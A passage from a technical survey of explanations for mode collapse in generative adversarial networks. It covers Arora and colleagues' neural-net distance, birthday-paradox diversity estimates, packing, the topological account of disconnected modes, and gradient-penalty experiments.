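where $\Psi(x)$ lists the outputs of the discriminator's hidden units. It is zero whenever the real and generated samples have the same average for each unit. With a single hidden unit, a generator that produces one point over and over can satisfy this, because it only has to find a point where the unit's output equals its average over the data.

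## The view that the discriminator cannot see what is missing

In No and colleagues' model, a discriminator with one fixed hidden unit cannot distinguish the data from a single repeated point. Real discriminators have many thousands or millions of parameters, but they can still compare two distributions in only a limited number of ways. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that, because of this limit, a generator can bring the loss almost to its best possible value while producing only a limited set of images.

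On this view, a collapsed generator has almost the same loss as a perfect one, whereas in the accounts based on cycling and local optima its loss is clearly worse, and the puzzle is why training doesn't find the better solution.

### The neural-net distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance both assume that the discriminator is the best one in a huge class of functions. Arora and colleagues wrote a single formula that covers both and also works for smaller classes:

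$$d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\phi(D)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\phi(1-D)\big]\Big\}-2\phi(\tfrac12)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of available discriminators, $\phi$ is a concave function, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}$ are averages over samples from the two distributions. The last term subtracts the score for pure guessing. If $\phi$ is the logarithm and $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the formula gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $\phi(t)=t$ and $\mathcal F$ contains only neural networks of one architecture, with $p$ parameters, it gives the neural-net distance:

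$$d_{NN}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[D]-\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[D]\big|$$

This is the largest difference that any such network can produce between its average scores on the two distributions. It is also closer than the Wasserstein distance to what a WGAN minimises in practice.

An unrestricted discriminator would reject even a perfect generator unless it had a very large number of samples. Arora and colleagues illustrated this with a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ in each. When $d$ is large, any two samples are about 1.4 apart. Even if the data and the generator both follow this distribution exactly, the Wasserstein distance between a set of real samples and a set of generated ones is at least 1.1 with high probability, unless the sets are exponentially large in $d$. The neural-net distance avoids this problem because a moderate number of samples is enough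 to estimate it, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a moderate number of samples from the whole distribution.

### How a small set of images can pass

Draw $m$ samples at random from the data distribution $\mu$, and let $\hat\mu$ be the distribution that produces only those samples, each with probability $1/m$. The corollary states that if

$$m\ge\frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(LL_\phi\,p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

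then $d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(\mu,\hat\mu)\le\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$. In this formula, $c$ is a universal constant, $\Delta$ bounds the values of $\phi$, and $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how quickly the discriminator's output changes with its weights and $\phi$ with its input. Leaving these aside, about $p\log p/\epsilon^2$ images are enough.

The proof begins with one fixed discriminator. Its average score on $m$ random images is close to its average on the whole distribution, and the chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ falls exponentially with $m\epsilon^2$. Because this chance falls so fast, the same images can give accurate averages for many discriminators at once. For scores between 0 and 1, about 3,800 random images are enough to bring the two averages within 0.05 of each other for every one of a million fixed discriminators, with 99% probability. For a trillion discriminators,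 about 6,600 images are enough, because the number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators.

A network's weights can take infinitely many values, but a small change in the weights changes the scores only slightly. Arora and colleagues therefore chose a finite grid of discriminators so that every discriminator is close to one in the grid. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly $p\log(p/\epsilon)$, which gives the $p\log p$ in the result. If the images match every discriminator in the grid to within $\epsilon/4$, they match every discriminator to within $\epsilon/2$. The remaining $\epsilon/2$ of allowed error covers the error from sampling the second distribution.

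The $m$ images are a fresh random draw, so none of them need be in the training set. A developer who checked such a generator for memorised photographs would find nothing wrong. More training data would not help, because the argument holds even if the discriminator trains on unlimited real images. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision resembles a network of moderate size, a small neural-net distance would also make the samples look realistic to people.

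They also proved that a mixture of roughly $p\log p/\epsilon^2$ generators and a discriminator that always outputs ½ can form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$. Each generator in the mixture may produce almost the same image every time. So a generator with limited variety can satisfy the usual condition for training to stop.

The theorem is less alarming when worked out for an actual discriminator. One DCGAN discriminator for faces in *PacGAN* has about 273,000 parameters. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and the constants ignored, $p\log p/\epsilon^2$ is about 340 million images, and few people would call a generator with 340 million different faces collapsed. A much smaller set might also fool the discriminator, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Finding out how much variety real GANs have therefore required measuring it.

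### The birthday paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based their measurement on the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ images with equal probability, the chance that $s$ samples contain no repeat is about $e^{-s^2/2N}$. Setting this to one half gives

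$$N\approx\frac{s^2}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.72\,s^2$$

For 23 people the formula gives 382 days, close to the true 365. A GAN's output is continuous, so exact repeats almost never occur, and the test looks for near-duplicates instead:

1. Draw a batch of $s$ images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Inspect those pairs by eye and decide whether any of them are duplicates.
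4. Repeat with new batches, and find the batch size at which at least half of the batches contain a duplicate.

On CelebA, which has just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, Arora and Zhang measured similarity by the distance between pixels, since the faces are centred and aligned. For DCGAN, about 400 images were enough for a 50% chance of a duplicate. For ALI, a GAN with an added encoder that maps images back to noise vectors, the same chance took about 1,000 images. They squared these numbers to estimate 160,000 and one million distinct images. The birthday paradox formula gives about 115,000 and 720,000. Arora and Zhang also found duplicates in 90% of DCGAN batches of 640 images, which implies about 89,000 distinct images, so the two DCGAN results agree fairly well.

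On CIFAR-10 they tested a Stacked GAN (no relation to Stacked MNIST), the best generator for that dataset at the time. It takes a class label as input, so they could test each class separately. The last column of this table applies the formula:

| Batch size with duplicates at least half the time | Classes | Estimated distinct images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cars, frogs | 1,800 |
| 100 | Cats, trucks | 7,200 |
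| 200 | Horses | 29,000 |
| 300 | Dogs | 65,000 |
| 500 | Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 180,000 |

CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 images of each class, so the generator's variety appears to have been lower than the dataset's for cars and frogs, but thirty times higher for ships. The discriminator was the same size for every class, so its size can't easily explain a hundredfold difference between classes.

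Arora and Zhang found that the duplicates were clearly different from the closest training images. The generator was repeating images of its own, which is consistent with the theorem.

### How reliable are the counts?

The main estimate for faces has already changed once. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Manisha and Gujar, 2018) gives the conference version's estimates as 640,000 for DCGAN and one million for ALI. The 640,000 figure corresponds to batches of 800 images, or about 460,000 distinct faces by the formula. With these estimates, ALI's advantage over DCGAN shrinks from a factor of six to less than two. The conference paper, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang), also proved that the training objective of encoder-based GANs such as ALI cannot rule out serious collapse.

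An independent repeat in *PacGAN* fits the revised figure better. Three reviewers voted on whether batches of 1,024 DCGAN faces contained duplicates. If DCGAN could produce 115,000 distinct faces, 99% of the batches should have contained duplicates, and if it could produce 460,000, 68% should have. Every batch contained duplicates with the smallest discriminator, but only 42%, 86% and 65% did with the three larger ones.

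Part of the uncertainty is over what counts as a duplicate. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) argues that visual inspection prevents false positives, because a person has to confirm every match. This catches errors in the automatic measure, but people can still disagree about how similar two faces must be. Arora and Zhang's 2017 paper gives no baseline result for real photographs. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to find candidate duplicates. It reports duplicates in more than half of batches of 250 and, by squaring the batch size, estimates about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of its training set. This estimate is hard to compare with DCGAN's, because two different pictures of the same person may count as a match.

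The test also assumes that all the images are about equally likely, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. More precisely, it estimates an effective number of images,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_x P(x)^2}$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of image $x$. A generator that produced one particular face 0.3% of the time and never repeated any other would have an effective number of about 115,000, even if it could produce billions of faces. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would be a failure in its own right. That is fair, but it is a different failure from a small support and might need a different remedy.

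Uneven output did occur in practice. In a test of a DCGAN trained on bedroom images, the closest pairs were corrupted images that shared a noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. Counting these as duplicates would give an effective number of about 440. Among the clean images, even the most similar pairs did not look alike, so there was no sign of limited variety.

Later repeats of the test have mostly used specialised generators. *Learning Generative Models of Tissue Organization with Supervised GANs* (2020) applied it to microscope images. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* (2020) replaced human judgement with similarity thresholds taken from the training data, and concluded that the support of the 3DGAN generator was significantly reduced. It cautioned that the estimate depends strongly on the definition of a duplicate, which is subjective and varies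 with the intended use. These results are not evidence that the DCGAN numbers apply to modern face generators.

### Does a larger discriminator give more variety?

If a limited discriminator causes collapse, a larger one should help. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs on CelebA with eight discriminator sizes and left everything else unchanged. The estimated number of distinct faces rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. They suggest that extra width stops adding useful capacity unless the depth also changes, and they call the experiment crude.

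*PacGAN* repeated the experiment with discriminators of relative sizes 1, 4, 16 and 25 and found no steady rise. Duplicates were least common at size 4. With only about 20 batches per size, some of the variation is noise, but the gap between 42% and 86% is about three standard errors.

Network size clearly mattered in Metz and colleagues' tests on Stacked MNIST. In the *PacGAN* experiments on a simpler test, with 25 Gaussian clusters in a grid, varying the number of parameters about tenfold had little effect. Perhaps all of those networks were large enough to represent 25 clusters. But the standard GAN still missed about eight, so its failure there needs another explanation.

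### Showing the discriminator several samples at once

A person shown one picture of a dog cannot tell that the generator always draws the same dog, but would notice if shown four of its pictures side by side. Minibatch discrimination uses this idea by adding a discriminator layer that compares each sample with the others in its training batch. *PacGAN* proposes a simpler method called packing, in which the discriminator receives $m$ samples together, all real or all generated, and gives them a single score. Packing requires enlarging only the discriminator's input layer.

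In the theory behind packing, a generator with distribution $Q$ exhibits $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-mode collapse if some region has probability at least $\delta$ under the data distribution $P$ and at most $\varepsilon$ under $Q$. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator omits everything below 0.2 and is even elsewhere. Another covers the whole range but puts 30% of its output in the lower half and 70% in the upper half, spread evenly within each. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any region. Both generators are at a distance of 0.2 from the data.

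An ideal discriminator that looks at single samples and simply labels them real or generated can separate the two generators from the data equally well. Packed samples break the tie, because a group is certainly real if any member of it is below 0.2:

| Samples judged together | Distance when the lowest fifth is missing | Distance when the halves are uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
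| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

If the distance between the real and generated distributions is $\tau$ for single samples, it can be at most $1-(1-\tau)^m$ for groups of $m$. A generator that drops part of the data and is otherwise faithful reaches that maximum, so packing penalises it as heavily as possible. The analysis assumes an ideal discriminator and unlimited data. Packing also offers little protection for rare modes. If the missing class is 1% of the data, the distance rises from 0.01 to only 0.04 with groups of four, and reaches 0.63 only with groups of about 100.

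The experiments gave large improvements. On Stacked MNIST, an ordinary DCGAN covered 79 of the 1,000 modes on average, and packing two samples raised this to all 1,000 in each of ten runs. The generator took two steps for each discriminator step here, which may be why the unpacked baseline was so poor. The gains were smaller but still clear in tests with reduced networks:

| Samples judged together | DCGAN, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | DCGAN, discriminator half the generator's size | WGAN-GP, small networks |
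|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 488 | 314 |
| 2 | 485 | 841 | 928 |
| 3 | 601 | 867 | 949 |
| 4 | 667 | 820 | 966 |

Minibatch discrimination was less dependable. It covered 264 modes with the quarter-size discriminator and 837 with the half-size one, but only about 25 in the full-size experiment. In that experiment its discriminator had 48 million parameters, compared with 4.3 million for the packed version. On the ring of eight clusters, it covered 4.3 on average, fewer than the 6.3 a standard GAN covered.

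Packing also made duplicate faces rarer. The share of batches with a duplicate fell from 100% to 33% for the smallest discriminator, from 42% and 86% to zero for the next two, and from 65% to 17% for the largest.

It is less clear why packing works so well. A generator that covers 79 of 1,000 equally common modes has a total variation distance of at least 0.92 from the data, so an ideal discriminator could easily reject it from single samples. Judging pairs raises the distance only to about 0.99. On faces, two random samples from a support of 115,000 would match only once in 115,000 pairs, so the discriminator can hardly have learned by spotting repeats. Packing probably changes the course of training in ways the theory leaves out. Packing also does not remove Arora and colleagues' limit, since a packed discriminator still has a finite number of parameters and the same counting argument applies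 to groups of samples.

### Discriminators designed for their generators

The small-support result does not mean that a GAN can reach a neural-net distance of exactly zero without matching the data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, proved that the distance is zero only for identical distributions, even if the discriminator is a single neuron, as long as its weights can adjust freely. (In No and colleagues' model they were fixed.)

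Training never reaches exactly zero, however, and a small distance guarantees very little in high dimensions. Let $d_{BL}$ be the bounded Lipschitz distance, a close relative of the Wasserstein distance. For a single neuron with the common ReLU activation and data in $d$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues showed that, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$d_{BL}\lesssim d_{NN}^{\,2/(d+3)}$$

To guarantee a $d_{BL}$ of 0.1 in one dimension, training has to bring the neural-net distance down to 0.01. In 100 dimensions, that distance would have to be smaller than $10^{-51}$.

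Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, found a way around this. A discriminator does not need to distinguish the data from every imaginable distribution, only from those that its own generator can produce. They looked for discriminators that satisfy

$$W(p,q)^{\alpha}\lesssim d_{NN}(p,q)\lesssim W(p,q)$$

for the data distribution $p$ and every distribution $q$ within the generator's reach, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. If such a discriminator finds almost no difference, the Wasserstein distance must also be small, so the generator cannot have dropped many modes. The discriminator can still be small enough to train on a moderate number of samples.

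For Gaussian data and a Gaussian generator, a single ReLU neuron is enough, with $\alpha=1$, though the guarantee weakens in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. For a generator that is an invertible neural network, a discriminator with one extra layer is enough, with $\alpha=2$. The result extends to some generators whose output lies on a low-dimensional surface, as images are thought to.

This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' theorem because the distribution that would fool the discriminator contains only a finite list of images, and an invertible network cannot produce such a distribution. The main weakness is the assumption that the generator can match the data exactly. The discriminators are also built for particular families of generator, and Bai and colleagues tested them only on synthetic data.

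### Is the discriminator at its limit?

Even if a generator with limited variety could fool every discriminator of a given size, training might never produce such a generator. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that backpropagation may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. Arora and Zhang ran the birthday test partly for this reason. The duplicates they found show that variety was limited, but not that the discriminator had run out of capacity.

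There is good evidence that trained generators often don't reach the near-zero neural-net distance that the theorem describes. Arjovsky and Bottou found that a newly trained discriminator could perfectly separate a well-trained DCGAN's samples from real images, so the distance was close to its maximum. Bai and colleagues make a similar observation and conjecture that poor optimisation causes low variety. However, the new discriminator may have detected flaws in individual images. A generator could correct those flaws without becoming more varied, and the discriminator's limited capacity might matter then.

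Training can also leave a discriminator with less power than its architecture allows. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues, 2018) describes an example by Li, Mądry, Peebles and Schmidt in which the data are an even mixture of two bell curves and the generator is a mixture of the same form with two adjustable centres. The discriminator marks two intervals as real, which is enough for it to be optimal. When the researchers recomputed the best intervals after every generator step, the generator always converged to the data. When both networks took ordinary gradient steps, training failed in most runs, and in some the generator's two centres merged into one. Sometimes an interval lay where the generator produced too many samples, and gradient steps shrank it until it disappeared, leaving the discriminator with one interval although its architecture allowed two.

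## The view that a continuous generator cannot reach separate modes

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) argues that no standard generator can match data that form separate clusters, whatever its weights, because it is a continuous function and its noise comes from a single unbroken region. Most other explanations of mode collapse assume that suitable weights exist and address why training doesn't find them.

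A picture of a bird presumably cannot change gradually into a picture of a cat while remaining a realistic picture of one or the other. But a small change in a continuous generator's noise vector makes only a small change in its output. If one noise vector produces a bird and another produces a cat, some vectors on the straight line between them must therefore produce images of neither animal. In topological terms, a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets.

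A continuous generator trained on data with separate clusters can produce stray samples between the clusters, change so steeply in the gap that few noise vectors map to points there, or leave out a cluster.

### How many samples land in the gap

Topology alone doesn't determine how many samples go astray. That depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most it can stretch the distance between two noise vectors. (Gradient penalties such as R1 limit the discriminator's slope, not the generator's.)

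Suppose the noise is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 1, and the data have a gap of width 2. If $L=10$, the generator needs an interval of noise at least $2/10=0.2$ wide to cross the gap. An interval of that width centred at 0 contains about 8% of the noise, so about 8% of the samples fall in the gap. With $L=100$, the interval shrinks to 0.02 and the share to 0.8%.

Moving the interval away from the centre also reduces the number of stray samples, but at the expense of one mode. These are the figures for $L=10$:

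| Centre of the interval | Samples in the gap | Samples in the smaller mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.10% |

Avoiding stray samples could therefore lead a generator to drop modes. Khayatkhoei and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a generator may leave out part or all of a cluster to keep the region between clusters small. The table also suggests that rare modes are most at risk. Covering a mode with 46% of the output adds about one stray sample for every six good ones, while covering a mode with 0.1% adds almost one for every good one.

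### Bounds on precision and steepness

More noise dimensions do not reduce the 8%. Among all regions of Gaussian noise with a given probability, a half-space has the least probability near its border, so a flat cut through the middle is the best way to divide the noise between two equal modes. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, used this fact to prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. If the data lie in two equally common pieces a distance $D$ apart, and the generator samples both equally, its precision $\alpha$ satisfies

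$$\alpha+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)^2/2}\le 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For $D=2$ and $L=10$, precision can be at most 92%, which agrees with the calculation above.

More modes create more borders, and Tanielian and colleagues proved that for a fixed $L$ the highest possible precision falls to zero as the number of modes grows, though slowly. With the same $D$ and $L$, and 1,000 equally common modes that take equal shares of the noise, their bound allows a precision of up to 81%. At $L=100$ the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit precision.

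Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, asked instead how steep a generator must be to match the data exactly. For two Gaussian clusters with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, they proved that

$$L\ge\sigma\exp\left[\frac{\|m_2-m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)^2}{2}\right]$$

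To produce two equal clusters with $\sigma=1$ and centres 4 apart, a generator must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 7.4. With centres 10 apart, the minimum rises to about 270,000, or about 18,000 if one cluster has only 1% of the data.

These figures are for an exact match, which is a very demanding standard. If each cluster in the second example ends at three standard deviations from its centre, the gap is 4 wide, and a generator with a constant of 100 could cover both clusters while placing only about 1.6% of its samples in the gap.

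### What GANs do with separated data

Salmona and colleagues trained a GAN on 50,000 points drawn from two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and 10. The GAN put few samples between the curves but lost parts of both. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing data without a discriminator, learned a less steep function and filled the gap with samples. When they varied the distance between the curves, the number of samples each model put in the middle was close to the minimum that its steepness allowed.

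A diffusion model trained on the same points covered both curves without filling the gap, probably because its many steps combined can form a much steeper function than any single step.

The researchers then limited the slope of the GAN's generator by using spectral normalisation to cap its Lipschitz constant at 1, and the generator settled on one of the two curves. The geometry explains this well, because a generator with so low a cap would put nearly all of its output in the gap if it divided that output evenly between the curves. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, dropping one of two equal modes scores better than an even split once the split would leave more than half of the samples in the gap. For a gap of width 2, that happens when the Lipschitz constant is below about 1.5.

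When Salmona and colleagues used a penalty to push the generator's Lipschitz constant toward 5, 15 and then 25, the GAN began to produce both modes but also became more prone to collapse. They see this as a trade-off between what a generator can represent and how stably it trains. Topology doesn't explain the greater tendency to collapse, because the topological argument implies that a steeper generator should be less likely to drop a mode.

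Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on points from four separate line segments. It produced stray samples that connected the segments, but these connections never crossed the centre of the figure in five runs, which suggests that training had kept the stray region small. A WGAN-GP trained on a mixture of 20,000 face images and 20,000 bedroom images produced some images that were part face and part bedroom.

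### Dividing the noise

If a connected latent space is the problem, splitting it up should help. In *BourGAN*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2018) replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of narrow Gaussians. To place them, they took a subsample of the training examples (4,096 was enough in their tests) and gave each example a position in the latent space, roughly preserving the distances between examples. Each position became the center of one Gaussian. They also added a loss term that penalizes the generator for distorting those distances.

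This latent space is still connected, because every Gaussian extends to infinity. But very little probability lies between groups of Gaussians, so the generator can cross a gap between modes there and produce few samples in the gap.

Xiao and colleagues compared BourGAN with four other methods on the ring of eight clusters and on a grid of 25. They counted a sample as stray if it was more than three standard deviations from the centre of any cluster:

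| Method | Ring: modes covered | Ring: stray samples | Grid: modes covered | Grid: stray samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 1.0 | 0.06% | 17.7 | 17.7% |
| Unrolled GAN | 7.6 | 12.0% | 14.9 | 95.1% |
| VEEGAN | 8.0 | 13.2% | 24.4 | 22.8% |
| PacGAN (packing) | 7.8 | 1.8% | 24.3 | 20.5% |
| BourGAN | 8.0 | 0.12% | 25.0 | 4.1% |

BourGAN did best overall, though slightly too few of its samples on the ring fell outside three standard deviations. A perfect generator would put about 1.1% of samples there, so BourGAN's clusters were probably too narrow. Its extra loss term also discourages collapse directly, so the gain in modes may not come from the divided noise.

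The row for packing is more informative about the cause. PacGAN draws its noise from one Gaussian, as the standard GAN does, yet it covered nearly every mode, and on the ring it produced hardly more stray samples than a perfect generator would. The connected latent space therefore can't be why the standard GAN produced only one cluster. On the grid, however, a fifth of PacGAN's samples were stray, and a divided latent space seems to help there.

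### Several generators

Khayatkhoei and colleagues kept the noise connected and used several generators, each of which can cover a different piece of the data. An additional network is trained to identify which generator made a sample, and training rewards the generators when it succeeds, which encourages them to produce different samples from one another.

If there are more generators than clusters and each must supply an equal share of the output, several have to split one cluster and can miss parts of it. The researchers therefore let the shares adjust during training. With ten generators on the four line segments, the shares of the redundant ones shrank to almost nothing and the stray samples disappeared.

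On MNIST, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of digit classes in the output and in the data was 0.0013 for a single-generator WGAN-GP, 0.0023 for several generators with equal shares and 0.0006 for several with learned shares. A generator that omitted one of ten equally common digits but was otherwise perfect would score about 0.036, far more than any of these. The single generator had therefore missed no digits, and using several generators with learned shares mostly improved the balance between classes and the quality of the samples.

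### Rejecting samples from the gap

A generator that minimises stray samples should be steepest in the gap between modes. Tanielian and colleagues tested this by estimating the generator's slope at each noise vector and discarding the steepest samples. On nine Gaussian clusters, almost all of the 70% of samples with the lowest slopes fell on the data. On MNIST, the steepest samples included ambiguous shapes between a 0 and a 6.

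| Method on MNIST | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| WGAN-GP, steepest 20% discarded | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| WGAN-GP with a latent mixture | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| Several generators | 93.4% | 92.3% |

This is good evidence that the steep region exists and contains poor samples, but not that it causes missing modes. Recall was already high with a single generator and a single Gaussian, and none of the remedies raised it, though discarding samples could not have added a missing mode in any case.

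Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, worked out the best way to divide the noise among more than two modes. If the modes are equally common and roughly equidistant, and they outnumber the noise dimensions by at most one, the best division has flat borders that all pass through the origin. Trained GANs came fairly close to this on simple data. A linear classifier predicted an image's class from its noise vector about 90% of the time on MNIST and 65% to 71% on CIFAR-10, but only 27% to 31% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Among CIFAR-10 generators of different widths, precision and the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98, though wider generators may improve on both for other reasons.

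### Transport maps with jumps

Lei, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Collapse and Regularity of Optimal Transportation Maps*, attribute mode collapse more broadly to discontinuities in the optimal transport map, which turns the noise into the data while moving probability the least total squared distance. This map can jump if the data's support is disconnected, or even if it is connected but not convex. They argue that a GAN searches for this discontinuous map among continuous functions, so training either fails to converge or finds one continuous branch of the map and misses the other modes.

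The extension to non-convex data is unconvincing, because a generator can use any map that produces the right distribution, not just the *optimal* one. For example, the points on a circle form a connected set that is not convex, yet the continuous function $G(z)=(\cos 2\pi\Phi(z),\ \sin 2\pi\Phi(z))$ spreads Gaussian noise evenly around it with a Lipschitz constant of only about 2.5.

An, Guo and colleagues (2020) turned the theory into a method in *AE-OT*. They train an autoencoder to compress images into short codes, use convex optimisation to find the discontinuous map from noise to codes, and decode the result, so no network has to represent the jumps.

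Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026) apply a version of this method to share prices in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*. They are also concerned that a Lipschitz generator cannot turn Gaussian noise into heavy tails. The map divides the noise into equally probable cells, one for each training example. The method produces new samples by interpolating between nearby cells, but not across steep borders.

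Since every training example has its own cell, no mode in the training set can be lost. But this is a poor test of the topological account. The method also removes the discriminator and the unstable game between two networks, so the other explanations would also predict less collapse.

### Are stray samples the larger problem?

By 2020, some proponents of this account no longer saw missing modes as its main consequence. Tanielian and colleagues assumed that GANs with gradient penalties or similar methods could cover most modes, and studied the stray samples that remained. Issenhuth and colleagues measured each class's share of the output and found that the shares ranged from 9.2% to 10.9% on MNIST and from 8.3% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10. A continuous generator can evidently reach ten classes in nearly the right proportions, although these figures don't measure variety within each class.

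It is also uncertain how often real data have gaps. Issenhuth and colleagues grouped images into clusters with the K-means algorithm and found that a linear classifier could separate the clusters with 93% to 98% accuracy. But K-means always draws flat borders between clusters, so a linear classifier could also separate clusters cut from a single round cloud of data with no gaps.

Whether a dataset has separate modes also depends on how one measures distance. Xiao and colleagues found only two modes in MNIST, the digit 1 and everything else, when they compared images pixel by pixel, but ten when they used a classifier's features. Salmona and colleagues call the question open for natural images, and suggest that GANs' good results on CelebA may mean that face photographs have no well-separated modes.

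A generator that receives a class label can use a separate function for each class, so it doesn't have to cross the gap between a lemon and a bird. Tanielian and colleagues point out that a single class can still have gaps, and they suspect that ImageNet's photographs of bubbles do. But BigGAN receives labels and still has low recall on lemons and broccoli. Those classes vary so little that gaps between modes are unlikely to be the reason.

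## Which cause do controlled comparisons support?

Most remedies for mode collapse change several things at once, so their success is weak evidence about its cause. WGAN-GP, for example, differs from a standard GAN in both its loss and its limit on the critic's slope. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative, but few exist, and most of those used small networks and artificial data.

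### Two losses and two penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained four versions of a small GAN on Stacked MNIST, combining either the classic loss or the relativistic pairing loss with either R1 alone or both R1 and R2. R1 penalises the discriminator's slope at real samples, and R2 penalises it at generated samples.

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
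|---|---|---|
| Classic | Diverged | 693 modes, KL divergence 0.927 |
| Relativistic pairing | Diverged | 1,000 modes, KL divergence 0.078 |

With both penalties, the classic GAN trained stably but still missed 307 modes, so stable training does not prevent mode dropping. Training with the pairing loss diverged without R2, so a loss with fewer bad local optima does not guarantee stable training.

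The classic GAN's output was also uneven across the 693 modes it reached. An even spread over those modes would give a divergence of 0.37, but its divergence was 0.927, equivalent to an even spread over only about 396 modes. The pairing loss came much closer to the ideal. With the usual 26,000 samples, even a perfect generator would have a divergence of about 0.02 by chance.

Huang and colleagues were testing their own method. They report no error bars, explaining that each experiment takes days or weeks, although their full-size Stacked MNIST model trained in seven hours on eight GPUs. Mode counts can vary a lot between runs, as they did in Metz and colleagues' tests on this dataset. A gap of 307 modes is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

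### Why R1 alone was not enough

The failure of R1 is a problem for the cycling explanation. Mescheder and colleagues had proved that either penalty gives local convergence with the classic loss, and the proof was later extended to the pairing loss by Huang and colleagues. Yet when Huang and colleagues varied the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100, the GAN with the pairing loss still diverged.

These proofs apply only close to an equilibrium, so they do not cover early training, when generated samples are far from any real image. R1 flattens the discriminator only at real images, so a powerful discriminator can still be very steep elsewhere. In the failed runs, the discriminator's slope at generated samples exploded. R2 limits that slope directly. With both penalties, the average squared slopes at real and generated samples were about equal even early in training.

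R2 may also help by counteracting vanishing gradients. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for the classic loss, R1 has roughly the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the real data, and R2 of adding it to the generated samples. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed adding such noise to remedy vanishing gradients, so the fact that training is stable with both penalties fits their vanishing-gradient theory as well as the cycling theory.

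R1 is sometimes enough to keep training stable. Huang and colleagues also trained a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, on photographs of faces, and it trained stably with R1 but not R2. In another test, applying the penalties only once every eight batches slightly worsened FID on photographs but made training fail completely on Stacked MNIST and on simple two-dimensional data. The training setup a GAN needs can evidently differ between artificial data and photographs.

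### Which accounts predict the missing modes?

The local-optima explanation correctly predicts that the pairing loss recovers modes that the classic loss misses. But Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed pairs, which real training does not use. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the pairing loss than for the local-optima explanation. The theorem also does not predict that the pairing loss diverges without R2.

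The cycling account predicts that damping will stabilise training, and the two penalties together did stabilise it, but the account does not predict that a GAN with stable training will still miss almost a third of the modes.

The difference between the losses is consistent with the claim that the loss matters, but it is not evidence for the Wasserstein distance in particular, since neither loss estimates it. The difference also seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' claim that limiting the discriminator's slope makes all losses equivalent, but there may be no real conflict, because that claim is most plausible when the limit is tight. Huang and colleagues report only one result for the classic loss with both penalties, so it is unclear whether a different penalty strength would have changed the count.

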